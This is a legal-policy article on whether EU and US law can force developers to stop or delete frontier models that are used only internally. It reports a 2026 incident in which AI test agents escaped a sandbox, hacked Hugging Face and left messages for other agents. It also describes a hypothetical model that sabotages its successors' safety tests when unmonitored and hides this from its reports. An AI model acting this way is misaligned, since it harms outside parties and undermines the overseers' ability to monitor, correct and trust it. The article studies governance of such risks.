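# Legal powers over frontier AI models used only inside the companies that develop them

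## What internal use of a frontier model is, and the 2026 incident that tested the law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers use these models for their own research and software work before selling them, and some models are never sold. Laws on dangerous products give regulators strong powers, including withdrawal (stopping a product in the supply chain) and recall (getting it back from users, or disabling it), but these powers usually begin to apply when the product reaches the market. A model that stays inside its developer's data centres may never reach the market, but it can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company had no plan to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for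 other developers. It is far from settled which authorities could force a developer to restrict, stop or delete a model like that, and under which laws.

### Internal deployment

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access and use only within the organisation that developed it. This differs from development, when engineers are still building the system and nobody relies on it, and from external deployment, when customers or the public can use it. An internally deployed model is already doing useful work, but only for its developer. As *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains, a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it.

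Training, testing and use are distinct in principle but overlap in practice. In training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In testing, or evaluation, staff give it set tasks to find out what it can do. Use means putting the model to work. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's description of giving staff several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while late-stage training continued. The same model can therefore be in training, under test and in daily use in the same week, which complicates any law that treats research and testing more leniently than use.

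*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. This definition is meant to cover released models that do safety-critical work inside the company, which the usual definition leaves out. It seems the better choice for disclosure rules, but the usual, narrower definition is more useful for working out who can stop a model, because once customers can use a model it has reached the market and there is a product for a regulator to withdraw.

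### The model and the system around it

A model by itself is a set of files. To act, it needs tools such as a code editor or a browser, permissions on a computer network, and software that feeds it instructions and carries out its outputs. The model together with all of this is an AI system. When the software lets the model take many steps in a row towards a goal, developers call the system an agent.

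A model can behave very differently depending on the software and instructions it runs with. After the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure when it faces hard cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the same weights run with the software and standing instructions of the commercial ChatGPT product.

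A legal order could therefore target either the system or the model. An order against the system could require the developer to remove the system's internet access or its permission to change code. That may remove most of the danger with little burden on the developer, but the developer can put the same weights into a different system the next day. An order against the model would have to cover every copy of the weights, and perhaps every later model that the developer derived from them.

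### What developers use internal models for

Much of the work is coding. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks also includes AI research, engineering, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. After the July incident, OpenAI had its own models search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses. Internal models may also help with ordinary office work, such as in a legal or personnel department.

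The internal use with the most far-reaching effects is building the next model. Internal models write training code, design experiments and generate training data for their successors. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable weaknesses into code or poison a successor's training data. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analysed the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Deleting the model afterwards might not undo the effect, since its influence could survive in the data it produced and in the models trained on that data.

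Internal models also tend to run with fewer restraints. A released model is usually trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and limits on use. Inside the company, Kwon and Casper write, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. These systems may be able to read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems, and employees may be able to rewrite the systems' standing instructions. Companies have reasons to allow this, since they know their employees better than they know anonymous customers, and refusals make it harder to study what a model can do.

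Before July 2026, OpenAI already had automated monitors reading its models' written reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but they did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the intrusion began.

### How far internal models run ahead

The time a model spends in internal use before release varies a good deal. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for the most advanced models. Its example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

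Some models are in internal use with no release planned. In August 2026 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The company also told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, as a standard part of its research.

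The developers supplied all these figures. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators have no reliable way to find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. If a company had a much longer lead and chose not to disclose it, this evidence would not show it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of test problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without safeguards that its commercial products have. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and began looking for solutions to the test on other companies' services, although no employee had directed them to attack anyone. In its first public statement on the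 incident, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym.

Two models took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. The main part was played by a research model, called the incident model below, that was comparable in scale to the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, only a small number of staff used it, for internal research. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a test configuration with reduced safeguards. It played a smaller part, but GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. A third model, also internal-only, later gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

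On 21 July OpenAI called the incident model a "pre-release model", and on 28 July it added that the model was an internal-only research prototype it had never intended to release. The difference could decide the case under a law that depends on a model's connection to the market, because only a pre-release model is on its way to customers. The evidence of OpenAI's intention here is its own statement.

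The incident model is also hard to classify under these definitions. It was being tested during the intrusion, which looks like development in Kwon and Casper's scheme, but a few researchers were using it in their work, which looks like internal deployment. A lawyer for OpenAI would presumably stress the testing, while a regulator would stress the use.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. According to OpenAI, between 10 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They obtained credentials for the company's production systems, accessed limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used customer accounts at other online services and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

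OpenAI had warnings before the incident. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it, added restrictions and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

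Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence that its models were behind the attack only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own network. Agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

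OpenAI then shut the model down itself. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the incident model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it halted all training and running of the incident model and of models derived from it. OpenAI wrote in its 28 July update that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. But on 29 July it had to shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed in its first sweep. The developer needed six extra days to find a copy on its own network, so an outside authority would struggle to check that a company had obeyed an order to stop.

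OpenAI also did not delete the model's weights. It moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. The technical report describes the conditions under which OpenAI may switch models back on, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has met them.

Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that fifteen US state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all records of the breach. That demand protects evidence but doesn't stop a model from being used, and it may count against early deletion if the weights are part of the evidence. Legislators also responded with bills.

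### A hypothetical coding model

The incident model is in some ways an easy case, because there was an identifiable victim and the developer wanted the model stopped. A hypothetical second case has neither feature. Suppose a developer based in California uses its own model every day to write code and generate training data for successor models. The weights are on servers in the United States. Most of the engineers who use the model are there too, but about forty work in an office in Dublin and reach it over the company network. The developer trained the model on web text that includes personal data about people in Europe and America. It has never sold the model or offered it to outsiders, and has never planned to.

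An internal audit then finds that the model is misaligned. In a small share of tasks, when it appears to be unmonitored, it weakens the safety tests that its successors will have to pass and leaves this out of its reports. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. The managers read the audit, add some monitoring and keep the model running, because replacing it would delay the next model by months. The invented model's uses resemble those of Anthropic's Model 2, but the misalignment and the managers' decision are made up, and nothing in Axios' account suggests that Model 2 has such a fault.

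For both models, the question is who, if anyone, could have ordered the developer to stop using the model or delete it. For the hypothetical model, an authority would have to learn of a danger that only the company knows about, and act before the model causes damage outside the company. For the incident model, the answer may depend on the date. Up to 10 July, only OpenAI had the warning signs, and an order would have had to rest on risk. By the end of July there was a victim and a public admission, but the model was already locked away, so an order would mainly have served to stop OpenAI from restarting it or to make OpenAI destroy the weights. The European Union has the most detailed AI statute of any large market, but Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that even its rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames.

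## How recall and withdrawal powers depend on a market

The AI Act takes many of its enforcement powers from EU product-safety law, and Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product-safety legislation at heart. Lawmakers designed withdrawal and recall for goods that a maker supplies to other people. These powers are poorly suited to a model that its developer uses but supplies to nobody, even if the Act covers the model.

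### From first sale to recall

A company developing an electric kettle can build prototypes and boil water in its own laboratory without having any duties under EU product law. Its duties begin when it places the kettle on the market, which means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of business. By then the kettle must meet the EU's safety requirements for electrical equipment, and the company must have assessed it against them, written technical documents and attached the CE mark.

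National market surveillance authorities then look for products that are dangerous or break the rules. Their powers come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Market Surveillance Regulation. An authority can demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, and buy kettles under a cover identity to take them apart. Under Article 16, it must act if a kettle does not conform to EU law, or if normal or foreseeable use is liable to endanger users' health or safety.

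The authority starts by ordering the company to correct the problem within a set period. The company may have to repair the fault, warn its customers or stop selling. If it does too little, or the danger persists, the authority must ban or restrict sales, or ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled. If the product is a kettle, for example, withdrawal applies to stock in warehouses and shops, and recall to kettles already in people's kitchens. Article 16 also lists destroying the product or making it inoperable, a remedy that doesn't require a supply chain.

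Making these powers depend on a sale makes sense for kettles. A faulty prototype mainly endangers the maker's own staff, whom workplace law already protects, and the danger to the public grows with the number sold. It makes less sense for the incident model, which caused harm without being sold. Safety law can apply without a market. EU machinery law also covers manufacturers that build machines for their own use, and a licensing regime can control an activity whether or not it involves a sale.

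American consumer law has a similar starting point. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the main duties and recall powers concern products "distributed in commerce". A company distributes a product in commerce if it sells it, introduces it into commerce, delivers it to be introduced into commerce, or holds it for sale or distribution after it has entered commerce. The manufacturer of such a product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, about any defect that could create a substantial hazard. After a hearing, the agency can order the company to stop distributing the product, notify the public, and repair it, replace it or refund the price. If the hazard is imminent, the agency can go to a federal court. An internal coding model falls outside the statute both because the developer has not distributed it and because the statute covers only goods meant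 for consumers.

### The AI Act's powers over models

The AI Act has one set of powers for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems. Under Article 88 (copy at ai-act-law.eu), only the European Commission can enforce the rules on models, which it does through the AI Office. The Commission's main powers range from requesting information to imposing fines. The wording below comes from the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026.

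The mildest power is to request information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member state representatives. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models, and providers of models that carry it have extra duties. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the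 AI Office may discuss internal testing and safeguards with the provider.

Next come measures. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

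The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring an information request or refusing access for an evaluation. None of these articles authorises officials to enter a data centre and switch a model off, so the provider always has to carry out the measure itself. A developer might accept the fine rather than comply if it thinks a few months' lead is worth more.

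### The AI Act's powers over systems

The Act's rules for AI systems are closer to ordinary product law. Under *Article 79*, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the operator to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system from being made available on the national market or put into service, or to withdraw or recall it.

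To issue an order under Article 79, the authority must find both a risk and a breach of the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary coding assistant. According to a recital that Springlex reproduces, the procedure is for high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and certain safety components of regulated products. Article 82 allows orders against systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, but only if they are high-risk.

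National authorities would not normally supervise a frontier developer's use of its own model. Under *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, with exceptions for some regulated products and for certain uses in policing, finance, critical infrastructure and the courts. This competence extends to a system's deployer when the deployer is also the provider. The description fits internal deployment almost exactly, though the drafters presumably had products like ChatGPT in mind.

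The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the current version of Article 75 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original article already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems, but only in general terms. The new Articles 75a to 75d set out these powers in detail. The AI Office can order a company to explain its systems, give access to them and preserve data. It can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms.

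If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and impose fines. It can also set periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company delays complying. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would pay up to about €2.7 million a day, or €1 billion over a year. Article 75a also gives the AI Office the corrective actions listed in Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. These include destruction, so the AI Act contains a power to have a dangerous AI system destroyed.

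The same amendments postponed most of the duties that the AI Office would enforce. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 to systems with the listed sensitive uses and from August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The amendments did not change Articles 79, 91 to 93 or 101.

### Recalling something from oneself

Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the Act covers internal models. Even if it does, it is unclear whether a developer can withdraw or recall a model that only it uses.

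The Act defines both terms for AI systems in Article 3. Withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent a system "in the supply chain" from being made available on the market. An internal system isn't in a supply chain, so an order to withdraw it would at most forbid a future release, and the developer could keep using it.

Recall fits internal systems better than withdrawal does. Its definition covers returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. An internal system cannot be returned because it is already with the provider, but the developer can take it out of service. However, the definition limits recall to a system "made available to deployers".

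A regulator would argue that the developer is a deployer, since the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. The definition of recall also omits the words "on the market", which appear in the definition of withdrawal. And the Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use "directly to the deployer or for own use", so a company can in effect supply a system to itself.

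The developer's lawyers could use that last phrase against the regulator. If supply to a deployer and supply for own use are alternatives, a company that keeps a system for its own use has not made it available to a deployer. In ordinary language, too, a recall involves one party calling something back from another.

The regulator's reading seems better. On the developer's reading, an authority could use the provisional measures in Article 79 to forbid a company to start using its own system, but not to make it stop once it had started. The July 2026 amendments could have settled the point, but both definitions are unchanged in the text of *Article 3* at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

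The regulator's argument is much weaker for models. The Act doesn't define withdrawal or recall of a model, although Article 93 uses both words. A court would probably borrow the definitions for systems, but the terms in them that help the regulator do not apply to models. Under Article 3, a deployer uses an AI system, and only an AI system can be put into service. A model can only be placed or made available on a market, and both involve supplying it to someone else. The third group of measures in Article 93, on market access, therefore probably does not cover a developer's own use of its model.

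### Which measures could reach the developer's own use

The compliance measures in Article 93 would not stop much either. They cover Articles 53 and 54, which deal with technical documentation, copyright, a public summary of training content and the appointment of an EU representative. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure are in Article 55, which Article 93 does not mention. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but Article 93 does not expressly allow it to request compliance with those duties. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes measures as a way to enforce the model duties generally, but recitals help courts interpret a law and cannot add a power that an article leaves out.

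Of the Commission's powers, requesting mitigation measures is the most promising for an internal model because the wording of this power does not depend on a market. The Commission could request that a developer cut a model off from the internet, bar it from working on safety tests, or have a person approve the code it writes. It could probably also request a pause until the developer has fixed a specific fault.

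A permanent stop would be harder to defend. The developer would argue that the drafters put the most drastic measures in a separate point, on market access, and that the Commission cannot reach the same result through the milder power to require mitigation. The Commission could reply that the separate point concerns supply to others, so it leaves open what mitigation may require inside the company. It could add that if no lesser measure works, stopping the model is the only mitigation available. This argument has some force, but it would be a weak basis for ordering deletion. Once the developer has put the weights in secure storage, the main remaining dangers are theft and a restart, and the Commission could address both with less drastic measures.

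The conditions are also demanding. The AI Office must first evaluate the model, and the evaluation must raise serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Under the Act's definition, such a risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A developer would object that a model without customers has no value chain. The Commission could answer that the model's errors pass into successors that the company sells.

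Under its powers over systems, the AI Office can order a company to make a system inoperable. Such an order would fit internal use well, but it requires a breach. Without one, the AI Office might rely on Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which lets an authority require a company to "eliminate the risk" as an alternative to ending a breach. However, under Recital 33 of the 2026 amendments, the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one, and its specific power to order corrections requires a breach.

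Destroying a system also does not necessarily mean deleting its model. A developer could dismantle everything except the weights and argue that the weights fall under the rules for models, which do not mention destruction.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the change on 2 August 2026 as a shift from informal engagement to compulsion. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published the next day, notes that refusing an information request is enough to bring a fine.

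The first information requests followed within weeks. On 26 August, the day of OpenAI's technical report, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It linked the letters to recent hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that the letters covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them in an interview.

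The Commission did not name the recipients of its letters, according to Nemko Digital. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them but notes that the Commission has not published the full list. Virkkunen said some providers had received no letter because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no letter may therefore be under closer scrutiny than one that did.

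In its published answers on the August changes, the European Commission called technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and said it expected to continue them. Staffing may partly explain this apparent preference. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The enforcement reported by early September consisted of information requests, the mildest of the formal powers. Nobody has yet tested in court whether a mitigation measure can apply to a company's own use of a model.

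### The two test cases

Suppose that the Act covers both test cases, and that both models are capable enough to count as carrying systemic risk.

The Commission could not have used these articles to prevent the intrusion, whatever warning signs it had seen, because the intrusion took place in July and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models began on 2 August. OpenAI had locked the incident model away before that date.

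Since August, the practical aim would be to control any restart of the model. Restricting market access would achieve nothing, because OpenAI never offered the model to anyone. A mitigation measure could require OpenAI to keep the weights locked, or to get outside approval before running the model again. The evidence of danger is strong, and Hugging Face hosts models for many other developers, which helps to show how the harm could spread along a value chain. But the AI Office would first have to evaluate the model, and testing its behaviour would probably mean switching it back on.

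Binding commitments look like the easier route. OpenAI has already published conditions for restarting its models. If it offered them as commitments in a structured dialogue, the Commission could make them binding, and OpenAI could no longer relax them at will. However, Article 101 does not list breaking such a commitment as a ground for a fine, whereas Article 75c expressly does for AI systems.

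The AI Office would struggle to order the destruction of the system in which the model ran. Breaking into another company's servers may well be a crime, but it is not one of the AI Act's banned practices, and a cybersecurity test agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The Commission would first have to find out that the hypothetical coding model misbehaves. A broad request under Article 91 could oblige the developer to hand over its audit, and the Commission could fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. Without the audit, an evaluation by the AI Office might find nothing, because the model misbehaves only when it appears to be unmonitored.

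If the Commission did obtain the audit, it would have a reasonable case for mitigation. The model weakens its successors' safety tests, so the danger could reach the public through any successor the developer releases. The Commission could request that the developer take the model off safety work and have staff check the code the model has already written. It could also request a pause, though the managers would probably contest one, and the threat of a fine might not persuade them.

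The AI Office's powers over systems would help less. The model's behaviour breaches none of the Act's rules on banned practices or transparency, and a coding tool is not a high-risk system. Even if the AI Office found a breach, its inspectors could enter the Dublin office but not the American data centre that holds the weights. Under the regulator's reading, cutting off the forty engineers in Dublin would count as a recall, but their American colleagues could keep using the model to train its successor.

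## Whether the EU AI Act covers a model its developer never releases

The AI Office can act against an internal model only if the AI Act applies to that model, and the Act doesn't state plainly whether it covers internal deployment. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the provision mentions only placing on the market.

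A developer that gives an internal coding agent to engineers in a European office has probably put a system into service there, but it may not have placed the underlying model on any market. This matters because the duties to assess systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the weights all concern models. If the Act covers only the agent, the developer has few duties, since an ordinary coding tool is not a high-risk system.

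Article 3 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. Only the definition of "putting into service" expressly includes supply for the provider's own use, which must be in the EU and for the purpose the provider intended. This definition applies only to systems.

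### Internal systems

In the May 2026 version of the chapter on internal deployment, Pistillo sets out four ways the Act could apply to an internal system. The most direct is through the developer's own use of the system. A company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, wherever it has its headquarters. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws equate it with making a product available, and a developer makes a system available when it gives its staff access. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. A system's intended purpose is whatever use its provider intends, which can be use by the provider's own engineers.

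This argument is persuasive. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers never sells it, but the Act can still cover the system because of the words "own use". A frontier developer that gives its staff a coding agent is in the same position.

The Act can also apply because of who uses the system, since Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of technical staff in the EU who use a coding agent that their foreign employer built overseas and offered to its staff worldwide. On Pistillo's reading, either the company or its staff could be the deployer. The company seems the better candidate, because a deployer uses a system under its own authority, and employees normally use their employer's tools under the employer's authority. If the European office belongs to a separate subsidiary, the subsidiary would be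 the deployer. The parent would then have supplied the system directly to a deployer, which also counts as putting it into service.

Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system is used in the EU. According to recital 12, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo argues that if a developer ran a system in America to automate AI research and its staff in Europe used the results, the Act could apply even though nobody in Europe had used the system itself. The provision sets no minimum amount of use, so in theory a single memo might be enough, but a court would probably look for more substantial use.

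Both of these routes concern systems. Neither brings in the model by itself.

### A broad reading of "placing on the market"

The remaining argument for coverage would apply to models as well as systems. Making a model available on the market includes supplying it for "use", even for free. The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business in its definition. Pistillo combines these definitions and suggests that a developer might place a model on the market by making it available in the EU for its own business.

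Pistillo finds this route weaker, for good reasons. It strains the natural meaning of "placing on the market", which suggests that somebody outside the company can obtain the product. It would also remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, since the two would differ only for uses with no business purpose. The drafters also worded the two terms differently, referring to own use "in the Union" but to making available for use "on the Union market".

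A further difficulty is that the *Blue Guide* itself generally does not treat a manufacturer as placing a product on the market when it makes the product for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use. The AI Act covers own use of systems but does not mention own use of models.

### How a model can come in through its system

Pistillo finds a different argument about models more persuasive. According to Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties for models apply alongside those for systems.

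Internal frontier models are almost always built into AI systems, because a model needs tools, permissions and software to do useful work. Once engineers in a Dublin office start using an internal coding agent, for example, the developer has put a system into service in the EU. Under recital 97, the model inside the agent then counts as placed on the market, and its developer takes on the duties of a model provider. A model that nobody has built into a working system would stay outside the Act.

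Kwon and Casper follow the same reasoning and conclude that most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies would come under the Act, although they describe key boundaries as untested. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, reaches a firmer conclusion. It rejects the reading that excludes internal models, because frontier developers build the models they use internally into systems.

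However, under the next sentence of recital 97, the duties for models should "in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and people's rights are not affected. This sentence is a developer's best argument for exemption in the recital, but Pistillo's chapter deals with it only in a footnote.

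Both conditions must hold. A model that drafts minutes of staff meetings would probably meet them. A model that screens job applicants would not, even if the company could easily hire without it, because the screening affects the applicants' rights.

In the text of the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the sentence after the exclusion states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to obligations, given the serious harm they could cause. A regulator would argue that a developer therefore cannot use the exclusion for a frontier model. The developer could answer that "always" means only that models with systemic risk do not get the relief from some duties that the Act gives providers of open-source models. It could add that the exclusion applies "in any case". The regulator's argument is slightly stronger, because the reason given for "always" is the danger of the model,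 and a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

### The Commission's guidelines

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who must comply with the rules for general-purpose models. They list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve people outside the company, such as offering a model through a programming interface or building it into a public chatbot. The ninth is using a model only for internal work, if that work is essential to something the company provides to outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

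Recital 97 describes when the duties do not apply. In this example, the guidelines treat every internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market, which the recital does not explicitly say. This inference is natural if one accepts that a model comes onto the market through its system, but the example does not mention the system.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees would probably have to resist a request or challenge a decision in court. The guidelines also require a case-by-case assessment and refer readers back to the *Blue Guide*, which gives the developer some grounds for a challenge.

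Another part of the guidelines may extend the Act to models that their developer never intends to release. The Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as a single model, including versions the developer trains further before or after release. If a developer sells one version of a model in the EU and gives another version extra training for its own researchers, the Commission would therefore regard the researchers' version as part of a model already on the market. The developer would then owe the duties for that version regardless of any argument about essential processes.

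This could cover many internal versions of commercial models, but it would not cover a model from a separate pre-training run if the developer has released no version of that model.

Coverage would also help the Commission learn that an internal model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider may learn this before training ends. The FAQ applies the duty to models "to be placed on the EU market". If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a developer that plans such use should notify the Commission even if it plans no release.

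Kwon and Casper are less optimistic about what regulators would learn. For models in purely internal use, they expect the EU to receive mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety processes. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of recital 97. Under the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that providers can sign to show compliance, signatories prepare a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. If internal use places a model on the market, that report should be due as well.

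### Whether coding and building the next model are "essential"

The guidelines do not explain "essential", and the two main uses of internal frontier models, coding and building successors, are not easy to classify.

For coding, much depends on whether the process or the model has to be essential. Both the recital and the guidelines use "essential" to describe the process. A software company cannot provide software without writing code, so on that reading coding for a product on sale is an essential process, even if the developer could replace the model. A developer would say that the model itself has to be essential, and that it isn't, because the company's engineers or another model could write the code.

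The reading that looks at the process seems better. The developer could object that it leaves almost nothing for the exclusion to protect at a technology company, but it still leaves uses such as summarising meetings, planning budgets and running experiments that never lead to a product. Even on the narrower reading, a company whose models write about 90% of its code might find it difficult to show that it could manage without them.

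Using an internal model to build the next model is a harder case. While the internal model generates training data, its successor is not yet a product and no third party receives anything. The developer could argue that the exclusion concerns products it provides now, and that a future product might never appear. The Commission could reply that a company selling frontier models has to keep producing them, and that training is as necessary to a model as coding is to an app.

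Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. Such work supports both current services and future models, so a developer could not easily separate the two. The Commission's case would be good where the developer has scheduled the successor model for sale, and much weaker where the internal model only helps with exploratory research.

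The condition about people's rights could also bring coding models under the Act, but only if read very broadly. Nearly every large language model has learned from text about real people. If that alone affected their rights for this purpose, the exclusion would cover almost none of these models. It makes more sense to ask how the internal process affects people, for example whether the company uses the model to monitor its employees or analyse its customers' private messages.

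### The case against coverage

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (September 2026), Andrš argued that the EU AI Act may cover models that their developers never release, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Andrš took up the question after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Andrš wrote that the question is especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help.

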